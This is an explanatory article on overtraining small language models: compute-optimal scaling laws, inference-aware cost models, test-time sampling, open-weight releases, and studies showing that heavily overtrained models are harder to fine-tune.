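# Overtrained small models and the spread of capable open-weight AI

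## Overtraining and open weights: the basic ideas

Overtraining means training a language model on far more text, for its size, than would be best if training were the only cost. The resulting model is smaller than the one that would make the most efficient use of the training budget, so it is cheaper to run. Overtraining is different from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new text. Many developers publish their overtrained models for anyone to download, and some of these open-weight models are now small enough to run on a laptop or a phone.

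### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in a training run. During training, software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Loss measures prediction error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 11%.

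Compute is the amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Running a finished model (inference) takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about 4N FLOP per token. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token in total, or 6 × N × D for a run on D tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses both formulas, as does much of the field. They are approximations, and they leave out the extra work that long inputs require.

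A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, those the token passes through. Memory depends on the total, because the next token may pass through any of the experts. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a free Chinese model for phones and PCs (WATTBA, *Open AI-model laat een slimme assistent taken uitvoeren op je eigen telefoon*, 2026), has 15 billion parameters in total and 2.5 billion active, as its name indicates. Each token takes about 5 billion FLOP, the same as in an ordinary ("dense") model with 2.5 billion parameters. But the weights fill about 30 GB at 16 bits each, six times what that dense model would need.

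### The Chinchilla result

With a fixed training budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. Until 2022, most developers chose large models. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. These developers were following earlier work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which advised that a developer with ten times the training budget should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

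Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was wrong. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between parameters and training tokens in three ways. First they trained each size of model for several different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine levels of compute and found the model size with the lowest loss at each. Finally they fitted a formula to all the runs. All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow in nearly equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. They trace part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the model shrink over a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length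 for every model, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

The test was a new model, Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but a quarter of its size. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter and, by the 6ND formula, about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a large range of tasks, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, over 7 points higher than Gopher. Twenty tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb, but it is a rough one, since the fitted formula put the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter.

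That formula also shows what happens to a developer who goes past the optimum:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. Training on more tokens shrinks only the third term, so an overtrained model keeps improving, by less and less, towards a limit set by its size.

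Measurements by Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* fit this picture. They trained ordinary models over a wide range of ratios, for comparison with a modified version of the standard design. Their 271-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.469 at 12.5 tokens per parameter (not counting parameters that only encode the vocabulary). Four successive doublings of the training text lowered the loss by 0.080, 0.061, 0.051 and 0.040. These losses were all measured on documents the model had not seen, so the improvement is not a result of overfitting. At 350 tokens per parameter the loss was 2.211, almost the same as the 2.205 of a 778-million-parameter model at 12.5. By the 6ND formula, the small model used about 2.6 times as much training compute as the larger one.

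### Why developers left the ratio behind

Hoffmann's team asked how to get the lowest loss from a training budget, and their calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every token that users generate, so training a smaller model for longer can save money overall if the model has many users. The team did note that Chinchilla was cheaper than Gopher to run and fine-tune.

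Developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models (models fresh from their main training) whose developers state both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. The median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. Below 1 billion parameters the median was about 6,800, and from 10 to 100 billion it was 210.

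The table gives individual examples. The ratios for Meta's Llama models, about 286 and 1,900, come from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). The newest dense models are from Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and laptops. *LFM2.5 2.6B* gives a training budget of 34 trillion tokens, and the model card for *LFM2.5-350M-Base* gives 28 trillion. Trinity Mini is a mixture-of-experts model from the start-up Arcee AI. Its token count comes from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and its size from Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

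| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the Chinchilla ratio | Training compute (6ND), FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 1 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7B | 2T | about 290 | 14 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8B | 15T | about 1,900 | 94 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Mini (2026) | 26B total, 3B active | 10T | 385 per total, 3,300 per active | 19 or 170 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
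| LFM2.5-2.6B (2026) | 2.69B | 34T | about 12,600 | 630 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LFM2.5-350M (2026) | 0.35B | 28T | 80,000 | 4,000 | 5.9 × 10²² |

(B = billion, T = trillion.)

The two ratio columns are easy to mix up. In an appendix, Roberts and colleagues write that Llama 2 7B had about 290 times the recommended ratio, but it had about 290 tokens per parameter, which is 14 times the recommended 20. They make the same mistake with Google's Gemma 7B, giving 857 times when the true multiple is about 43. The error appears only in a survey of related work and does not affect their experiments, but anyone who copies the number overstates the trend twentyfold. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) correctly puts the open model OLMo-7B, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, at 17.5 times the Chinchilla ratio.

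A model can have a high ratio without a large training run. LFM2.5-350M has the highest ratio in the table and used the least compute, about a tenth of Chinchilla's. LFM2.5-2.6B used nearly as much compute as Chinchilla but has one twenty-sixth as many parameters.

### Other ways to make a small model better

Overtraining is only one reason why small models have improved. It raises the training compute (6ND) of a model of a given size (N), whereas better data can improve a model without changing either number. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a 950-million-parameter model trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7% of what the Chinese developer Qwen used for its Qwen3 models. It matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning benchmarks with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The comparison is imperfect because the model is also about 50% larger than Qwen3-0.6B, but token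 count alone clearly does not determine performance.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes a small Qwen3 model that was first trained on 36 trillion tokens in the ordinary way, then distilled from a larger Qwen3 model with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The 6ND estimate of the small model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger one. Liquid AI also used distillation in the last stages of training LFM2.5-2.6B, so that model's scores cannot be attributed to its 34 trillion training tokens alone.

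A user can also apply more compute when running the model, for instance by letting it reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Generating k answers raises the compute per token from 2N to 2Nk, so a small N makes a large k practical. Training compute does not include any of this additional compute.

### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some developers publish more than the weights. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents five "fully open" base models from the research institute Ai2, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their code.

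OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B*, from September 2026, is a good example of what an open-weight release contains. The weights come under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, in several file formats for servers, laptops and Apple computers. The release also includes copies of the model from four stages of training, the earliest from before any fine-tuning, and guides to four fine-tuning tools. The training data is also public. In a disclaimer at the end, OpenBMB tells users to "configure their own safeguards".

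Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a relatively small set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and anyone with the weights can use it to change the assistant again. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or fail at them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, monitor use and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out all of these measures, so only the safeguards in the weights themselves remain. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo those safeguards by changing the weights.

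Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the model takes less memory. A model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 GB at the usual 16 bits. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a good 4-bit version takes 18 GB, which is still too much for a phone or most laptops. The company's own version limits each weight to two values, with a shared scale for each group of weights, and takes 3.9 GB, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. Quantization does not change the number of parameters or the compute used in the original training.

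Nobody can recall a published model. The weights are ordinary files that run without a connection to the developer, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. A flaw discovered after release, or an ability that nobody had tested for, therefore stays in circulation. Copies also multiply quickly. Hugging Face's *Models*, the catalogue of the main site for sharing models, listed about 3.2 million entries in late October 2026. Qwen3.8-27B had 7.52 million downloads, and a third party's altered version with "Uncensored" in its name had 1.73 million. A compressed copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made by an outside research group, had 1.38 million downloads, compared with 117,000 for the original. These figures don't equal the number of users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

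This makes three questions pressing. Who can now run capable systems, and on what hardware? How much money, time and skill does it take to fine-tune away the safeguards of a model that anyone can download? And do legal thresholds based on parameter count or training compute still track risk when a developer can give a model that runs on a phone as much training compute as Chinchilla had?

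## Scaling laws that count the cost of using a model

Developers began to weigh inference costs more heavily after the releases of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, when demand overwhelmed providers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. Overtraining let them raise training compute without making models larger, as happened between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Researchers have since worked out how much smaller the model should be, how much more text it needs, and how many tokens it must process for users before the savings on inference exceed the cost of the extra training.

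### Fixing the quality and minimising the total

The starting point is Hoffmann's loss formula, L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, with the published values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann's team fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem round. They fixed the loss at some value ℓ and looked for the cheapest way to train a model to that loss and then serve S tokens over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers:

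minimise 6ND + 2NS, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

If nobody uses the model (S = 0), the cheapest pair of N and D is the Chinchilla one. Otherwise the problem has no general solution in closed form, and Sardana's team solved it numerically. Their equations do give a simple condition that the best pair must meet:

αA/Nᵅ = (βB/Dᵝ) × (1 + S/3D)

The left side measures how much the loss falls when N grows by a small percentage, and βB/Dᵝ measures the same thing for D. Without users, the two are equal at the optimum. The 3 is there because a training token takes three times as much compute as a served one. As S grows, the developer stops adding parameters earlier, since every served token passes through them.

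Suppose a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. With the coefficients that Sardana's team used, the 13B model needs about 0.58 trillion training tokens. Training takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP and serving takes 5.2 × 10²². A 7B model reaches the same loss after about 1.24 trillion tokens. Training it takes slightly more compute, 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, but serving takes only 2.8 × 10²², so the total falls by 17%. If the developer wants 30B quality and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much text as the 30B model would need, which reduces total compute by 28%. The reduction is small when demand is low, at only 2.6% for a developer who wants 7B quality and serves 0.2 trillion tokens.

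The method assumes that developers can forecast demand before training and that two models with the same loss will attract the same demand. Sardana and colleagues note that the smaller model may attract more because it responds faster.

### From FLOP to dollars

These optimal models have about 180 and 330 tokens per parameter, well below the median of 1,040 that Huang and colleagues found for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Part of the gap may come from counting FLOP instead of money. A chip processes many tokens at once during training, but it generates an answer one token at a time and spends most of that time waiting for data from memory.

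Sardana's team therefore also calculated the cost in dollars. They assumed that training and reading prompts use 50% of a chip's peak speed, that generating answers uses only 1%, and that developers serve the model on cheaper chips with 8-bit weights. Under these assumptions, generating a token costs about six times as much as training on one, even though it takes a third as many FLOPs.

For a model that matches the quality of a 30B model and serves 5 trillion tokens, the FLOP calculation gives 16.4B parameters trained on 3.27 trillion tokens. The dollar calculation gives 8.58B parameters trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, about 1,400 tokens per parameter, and cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, is close to this.

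The 1% figure is at the low end, however. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kinetics* that providers serve many requests in one batch, so each read of the weights from memory is shared across those requests. Better use of the chips would move the dollar result back towards the FLOP result.

### A worked example: 8 billion parameters against 60 billion

Training a model the size of Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the published coefficients, the size term A/Nᵅ is 0.175 and the text term B/Dᵝ is 0.084, so the predicted loss is about 1.95. A 60B model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter, has a size term of 0.088 and a text term of 0.170. Its predicted loss matches the smaller model's to within 0.001, and training it takes 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

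The 8B model therefore takes 1.7 times as much training compute as the larger model but has 7.5 times fewer parameters. Legal thresholds based on FLOP and on parameters would rank the two models in opposite orders. The extra training takes 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 8B model saves 2 × 52 billion FLOP on each token served, so it makes up the difference after about 2.8 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in about nine months. Someone who downloads the weights does none of the training, so the small model saves them compute from the first token.

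The 8B model's advantage looks smaller against a better baseline. The 60B model follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but the published coefficients imply that a higher ratio is best. By the same formula, a model with about 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 1.95 with the least training compute. That model has only 3.3 times as many parameters as the 8B model. The 8B model takes twice as much compute to train, and the compute saved in serving it offsets the extra training compute only after about 10 trillion tokens.

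The published coefficients are also inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points read off a chart in the Hoffmann paper. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the original fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further bias. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with Hoffmann's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with both. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

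With these values, the 8B model has a loss of 2.022 and the 60B model has a loss of 1.983. More training text could not close this gap, because the 8B model's loss would level off at 1.990. A model with about 34 billion parameters would match the 8B model's loss after training on 0.64 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The 8B model takes 5.5 times as much compute to train, but its total compute for training and serving falls below the 34B model's after about 11 trillion served tokens.

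The corrected coefficients weaken the case for milder overtraining much less. A developer who replaces a 13B model with a 7B one still saves more than a quarter of the total compute at 2 trillion served tokens. There is therefore a solid case for halving a model's size, but cutting it to a quarter is justified only if the model will be used very heavily.

### What 47 training runs showed

Hoffmann's runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, and few of them went far above 100 tokens per parameter. To test whether the formula holds beyond this range, Sardana's team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, using each piece of text only once. They measured the loss and scored the models on a large set of tests of knowledge, common sense, reading, language and symbolic problems.

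The loss kept falling and the average test score kept rising all the way to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but only the 150-million-parameter model was trained that far. The 370-million-parameter model stopped at 1,000 tokens per parameter, the 2.5-billion one at 500, and the 6-billion one had a single run at 20. No run combined a size near 8 billion parameters with heavy overtraining. Some released models, such as Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B and LFM2.5-350M, are beyond the whole tested range.

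The gains at high ratios of tokens to parameters were smaller than a standard fit predicts. Sardana's team first fitted the formula to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, then added the longer runs step by step, and the fitted curves became flatter each time. A fit based only on ordinary runs therefore overestimates the benefit of more training text for an overtrained model. None of the fits matched the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, which suggests that the formula is too simple to describe both very small and larger models.

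The fit to all 47 runs has E = 1.45, A = 33.66, B = 138.9, α = 0.18 and β = 0.24. Its dataset and model design differ from Hoffmann's, so the loss values are not comparable, but the fit can be used for the same comparison. The table shows how the 8B example changes with the coefficients.

| Coefficients | Larger model with the same loss as 8B on 15T tokens | Training compute of the larger model, FLOP | Training compute of the 8B model, as a multiple | Served tokens before the 8B model pays back |
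|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, at 20 tokens per parameter | 60B on 1.2T | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 2.8T |
| Published, cheapest match | 26B on 2.3T | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.0 | 10T |
| Corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, cheapest match | 34B on 0.64T | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 | 11T |
| Sardana and colleagues, all 47 runs, at 20 tokens per parameter | 29B on 0.57T | 9.8 × 10²² | 7.3 | 15T |

In the last three rows, the 8B model is equivalent to one with roughly 26 to 34 billion parameters. That is still a large reduction for anyone short of memory, but about half of what the 60B comparison suggests.

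### The critical model size

An earlier argument held that overtraining would soon reach a limit. *Go smol or go home* (de Vries, 2023) used Hoffmann's formula to calculate how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. Halving the compute-optimal size takes 20% more compute, but the requirement rises steeply after that. De Vries put the "critical model size" at about 30% of the compute-optimal size, where training compute doubles, and argued that going much smaller would be nearly impossible in practice. He described it as a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard threshold.

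The blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with the corrected coefficients. The table gives the training compute for each size as a multiple of the compute-optimal model's. (The published-coefficient figure for 20% follows from de Vries's formula and does not appear in his post.)

| Size relative to the compute-optimal model | Published coefficients | Corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
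| 75% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 15.4 |

Educating Silicon places Llama 3 8B near the bottom row of its table, at 10 to 15 times the training compute, but this is a misreading. The table lists total training tokens relative to the optimum, and the blog compares that column with tokens per parameter. The blog puts Llama 3 8B at 75 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, which matches the 25% row, with 4.6 times the compute.

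Sardana and colleagues replied to de Vries that they found no evidence for a critical size, because the loss never levelled off in their test runs. They added that behaviour could still change beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter. But their answer does not fully meet the objection. A small model can keep improving without ever reaching the loss of a particular larger model, because its size term A/Nᵅ stays the same however much text it sees. The formula therefore implies a minimum size for any given loss. Relative to the compute-optimal model, this minimum is (β/(α+β)) to the power 1/α, or about 10% with the published coefficients and 15% with the corrected ones. Training compute becomes impractically large well before a model is that small. At 15% of the optimal size, the corrected formula gives almost 600,000 times the training compute of the compute-optimal model.

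De Vries was right about the shape of the curve, but 30% of the optimal size was not a practical lower limit. Meta trained Llama 3 8B at about 31% of the optimal size by the published coefficients, and 24% by the corrected ones.

### How far to trust the predictions

Other experiments support the finding that overtrained models improve smoothly. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at ratios up to 640 tokens per parameter. They subtracted the irreducible loss E and plotted the remaining loss against training compute on logarithmic scales. Models with the same ratio fell on a straight line, and the lines for different ratios were parallel. From a few small runs, they accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens, which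 took 300 times as much compute as the small runs combined.

One of the small runs was heavily overtrained, at 320 tokens per parameter, and this seems to matter. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that predictions for overtrained models get worse when the fit includes only compute-optimal runs. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, the size term and the text term shrink together, so the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. The problem is worse when α and β are nearly equal, as they usually are. In experiments with about 1,900 small models, fits to runs without fixed ratios predicted new models better than fits to runs at 12 fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons.

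*Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 400 models with up to 7 billion parameters, found that gains slow sooner when the training text is repetitive. It also found that the return on compute falls as the ratio rises to 50 tokens per parameter, then stays about the same up to 1,700. Gadre's team saw no such fall above 20. The results may differ because Chen's team did not subtract E before measuring the slope. Neither team found a point where gains suddenly stopped.

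Even a good set of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty about much larger ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of runs from earlier papers and searched for all the coefficients that fit them at least as well as the standard method's answer. At 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the compute these fits predicted for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The 8B example is a similar extrapolation, to 30 times as many tokens as Hoffmann's longest runs, so multiples such as 5.5 are rough estimates.

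All of these calculations also use loss as a proxy for ability, which works well on average. Sardana's team found that loss and average test score were tightly correlated, and Gadre's team predicted the average error of a 6.9B model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict, and a small model with the same loss as a large one may not have the same strengths.

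### The Train-to-Test law

Sardana's law assumes that a model answers each request once. But a user with a hard problem can ask the same model many times and keep an answer that works. Roberts and colleagues account for these repeated attempts in Train-to-Test scaling, a method for choosing the model size N, the training tokens D and the number of attempts k together.

They measure success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

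pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability p = 10% of being correct, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer. But each attempt uses compute, so Roberts's team set a training budget of 6ND and a separate inference budget of 2Nk. For a fixed inference budget C, the number of attempts is k = C/(2N), so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts.

A budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP allows about one attempt with a 901-million-parameter model, or 27 with a 37-million-parameter model. If the large model solves a problem 30% of the time, the small model needs a success rate of only 1.3% per attempt to do equally well. The extra attempts therefore give the small model an advantage, provided that it has some chance of success. Overtraining raises that chance without increasing the compute needed for each attempt.

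The first version of the law adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ

Here L is the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over the questions in a test, and G and γ are two more fitted constants. Replacing k with C/2N turns the last term into G × (2N/C)ᵞ, so adding parameters lowers the size term but raises this one. The best model is therefore smaller than under the Chinchilla rule, and the same training budget covers more text.

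The second version predicts pass@k directly, so it must account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model solves half the questions 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 10%, but its average pass@10 is only 45%, compared with 65% if every question had a 10% success rate, because repeated attempts don't help with questions the model can never solve. Roberts's team model the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They make its mean and width depend on the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts, then calculate pass@k from the distribution.

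They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study of compute-optimal training, and the team trained the other 21, which were overtrained. The eight tests included predicting the last word of a passage, school science questions and simple arithmetic. The team set the inference budget at 140 billion FLOP per token, the compute needed to run the 70B Chinchilla once, and extended the predictions to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both versions predicted that the best models would be much smaller and more overtrained than those given by the Chinchilla rule.

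They tested the law by fitting it to the 85 older models alone and then predicting the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The first version was off by 2.8% and the second by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. They also compared the best overtrained model with the best model under ordinary Chinchilla scaling, using the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and inference budget of 2 × 10⁹. The overtrained model scored higher on all eight tests. It had 37 million parameters and, by the 6ND formula, about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. On last-word prediction it scored 49.9%, against 27.3% for a model with 455 million parameters. On the arithmetic test it scored 57.9%, against 18.4% for a model with 901 million.

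Some of these wins mean less than they seem to. On elementary science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%, so neither model was useful. On five of the eight tests, the comparison model had 901 million parameters and, by the 6ND formula, only about 5 tokens per parameter. This kind of model does best with a single attempt, and the budget allowed little more than one.

The overtrained models still did better after Roberts's team fine-tuned the models on three of the tests. When the team fine-tuned only on the answers, a model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8% on science exam questions, compared with 57.6% for one with 347 million. The best ratio moved slightly back towards Chinchilla's, which fits with other evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

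### Where many cheap attempts stop paying

Every model in these experiments had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tests were simple enough for models of that size. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. That is reasonable when software can check the answer, as it can for some proofs and for programs that have to pass tests. For a medical question or a plan, the user still has to pick out the right answer, which may be only one of 27 attempts.

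The inference budget is also simplified, because the formula 2Nk counts only the computation done with the parameters. To generate each new token, a model also uses stored data about the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache. This cache does not shrink in proportion to the model. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Sadhukhan and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache, about three times the size of its weights. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB.

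When they counted this work and the time spent moving data, small models looked much less efficient. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and programming, and calculated the computing resources needed based on a data-centre chip. Below about 14 billion parameters, using extra compute for a larger model helped more than using it for more attempts or longer reasoning. Above that size, more attempts became worthwhile. For a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was about 7 billion parameters.

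The two results apply to different situations. Roberts's team used tests with very short answers, where the cache hardly matters, and could choose how to train each model. Sadhukhan's team tested finished models on problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning. Sadhukhan's team also found that sparse attention, in which the model uses only part of the earlier text, removes much of the cache's overhead and makes additional attempts worthwhile again. Their advice to move up to a 14B model applies only to people who can run one. Its weights take about 28 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so someone with an ordinary laptop may have to run a smaller model more times instead.

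## Experiments on altering overtrained models

Scaling laws describe a model at the end of its main training, or pretraining, but most people use models only after fine-tuning, quantization or both. Since 2024, several research groups have tested how these changes affect overtrained models. In many experiments, the changes do more damage to models trained on more text, but other training settings also have a large effect.

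### Fine-tuning the OLMo checkpoints

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, or copies of the model, from many points in a training run of 3 trillion tokens. Springer's team fine-tuned these checkpoints on the same data and compared the results. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of adjustments during training) that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

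Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more text. This changed after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint then scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining did not improve the finished assistant. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. The team called the effect "catastrophic overtraining", although the loss was only 2 to 3%.

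When the team taught the model to answer questions about images, scores on the image task kept rising with more pretraining, but the model lost more of its earlier abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the checkpoints with the most pretraining ended up worse than earlier ones.

The team found no such decline in 7B models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but these models may not have been trained on enough tokens to show one. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, whereas OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7B model would begin to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

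The checkpoints all come from one run in which the learning rate fell as training went on, so the later checkpoints had a lower learning rate and were also trained on more text. Springer's team pointed out this problem and ran a second set of experiments to remove it.

### Controlled runs and the noise test

For these experiments, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own learning-rate schedule that reached zero by the end of training. The main results come from the 30-million-parameter models, which were trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

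The simplest test adds random noise to every weight, at the same strength for every model, and measures how much worse each model becomes at predicting web text. The noise did more harm to models that had been trained on more text, a pattern the team called "progressive sensitivity". Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern on six datasets covering mathematics, code, question answering and text classification.

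Training on more text lowers the unaltered model's loss by smaller and smaller amounts, while the harm from a given alteration keeps growing. The altered model improves with more pretraining at first, then gets worse once the added harm exceeds the improvement. Its loss plotted against the amount of training text is therefore U-shaped. With stronger noise or a higher learning rate, the loss reaches its lowest point earlier in pretraining.

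The team also proved that this happens in a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But it also gives the noise another part of the network to disrupt, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the strength of the noise. The net change in error is

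2dγ²σ − σ²

If 2dγ² equals 1, learning a pattern of strength 3 lowers the error by 6 overall, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The network learns weaker patterns as training continues, so with enough noise it eventually learns ones that raise the error overall. The proof shows how the effect can arise, but real language models are far more complicated, so it doesn't predict when the effect will occur in them.

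In practice, people adjust the learning rate for fine-tuning instead of keeping it fixed. When Springer's team did this for the 30-million-parameter models, more pretraining eventually hurt performance on the fine-tuning task for two of the six datasets and prediction of ordinary web text for four. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

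Later work looked for the source of this sensitivity in the shape of the loss around the finished model. If small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, the model sits in a narrow valley, and researchers call it sharp. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × (curvature in that direction)

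The estimate usually exceeded the actual damage in a 60-million-parameter model, especially after long pretraining, so it is better read as a rough upper limit.

The learning rate affects which valleys training can settle in. In a valley with curvature h, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the model leaves the valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of narrow valleys, and lowering it lets the model move into them. Most developers lower it towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss.

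*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) tested this explanation on published checkpoints. The clearest case is SmolLM3, an open 3B model trained on 11 trillion tokens. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and then rose steeply. The loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Apertus 8B, another open model with this kind of schedule, showed the same rise in sharpness.

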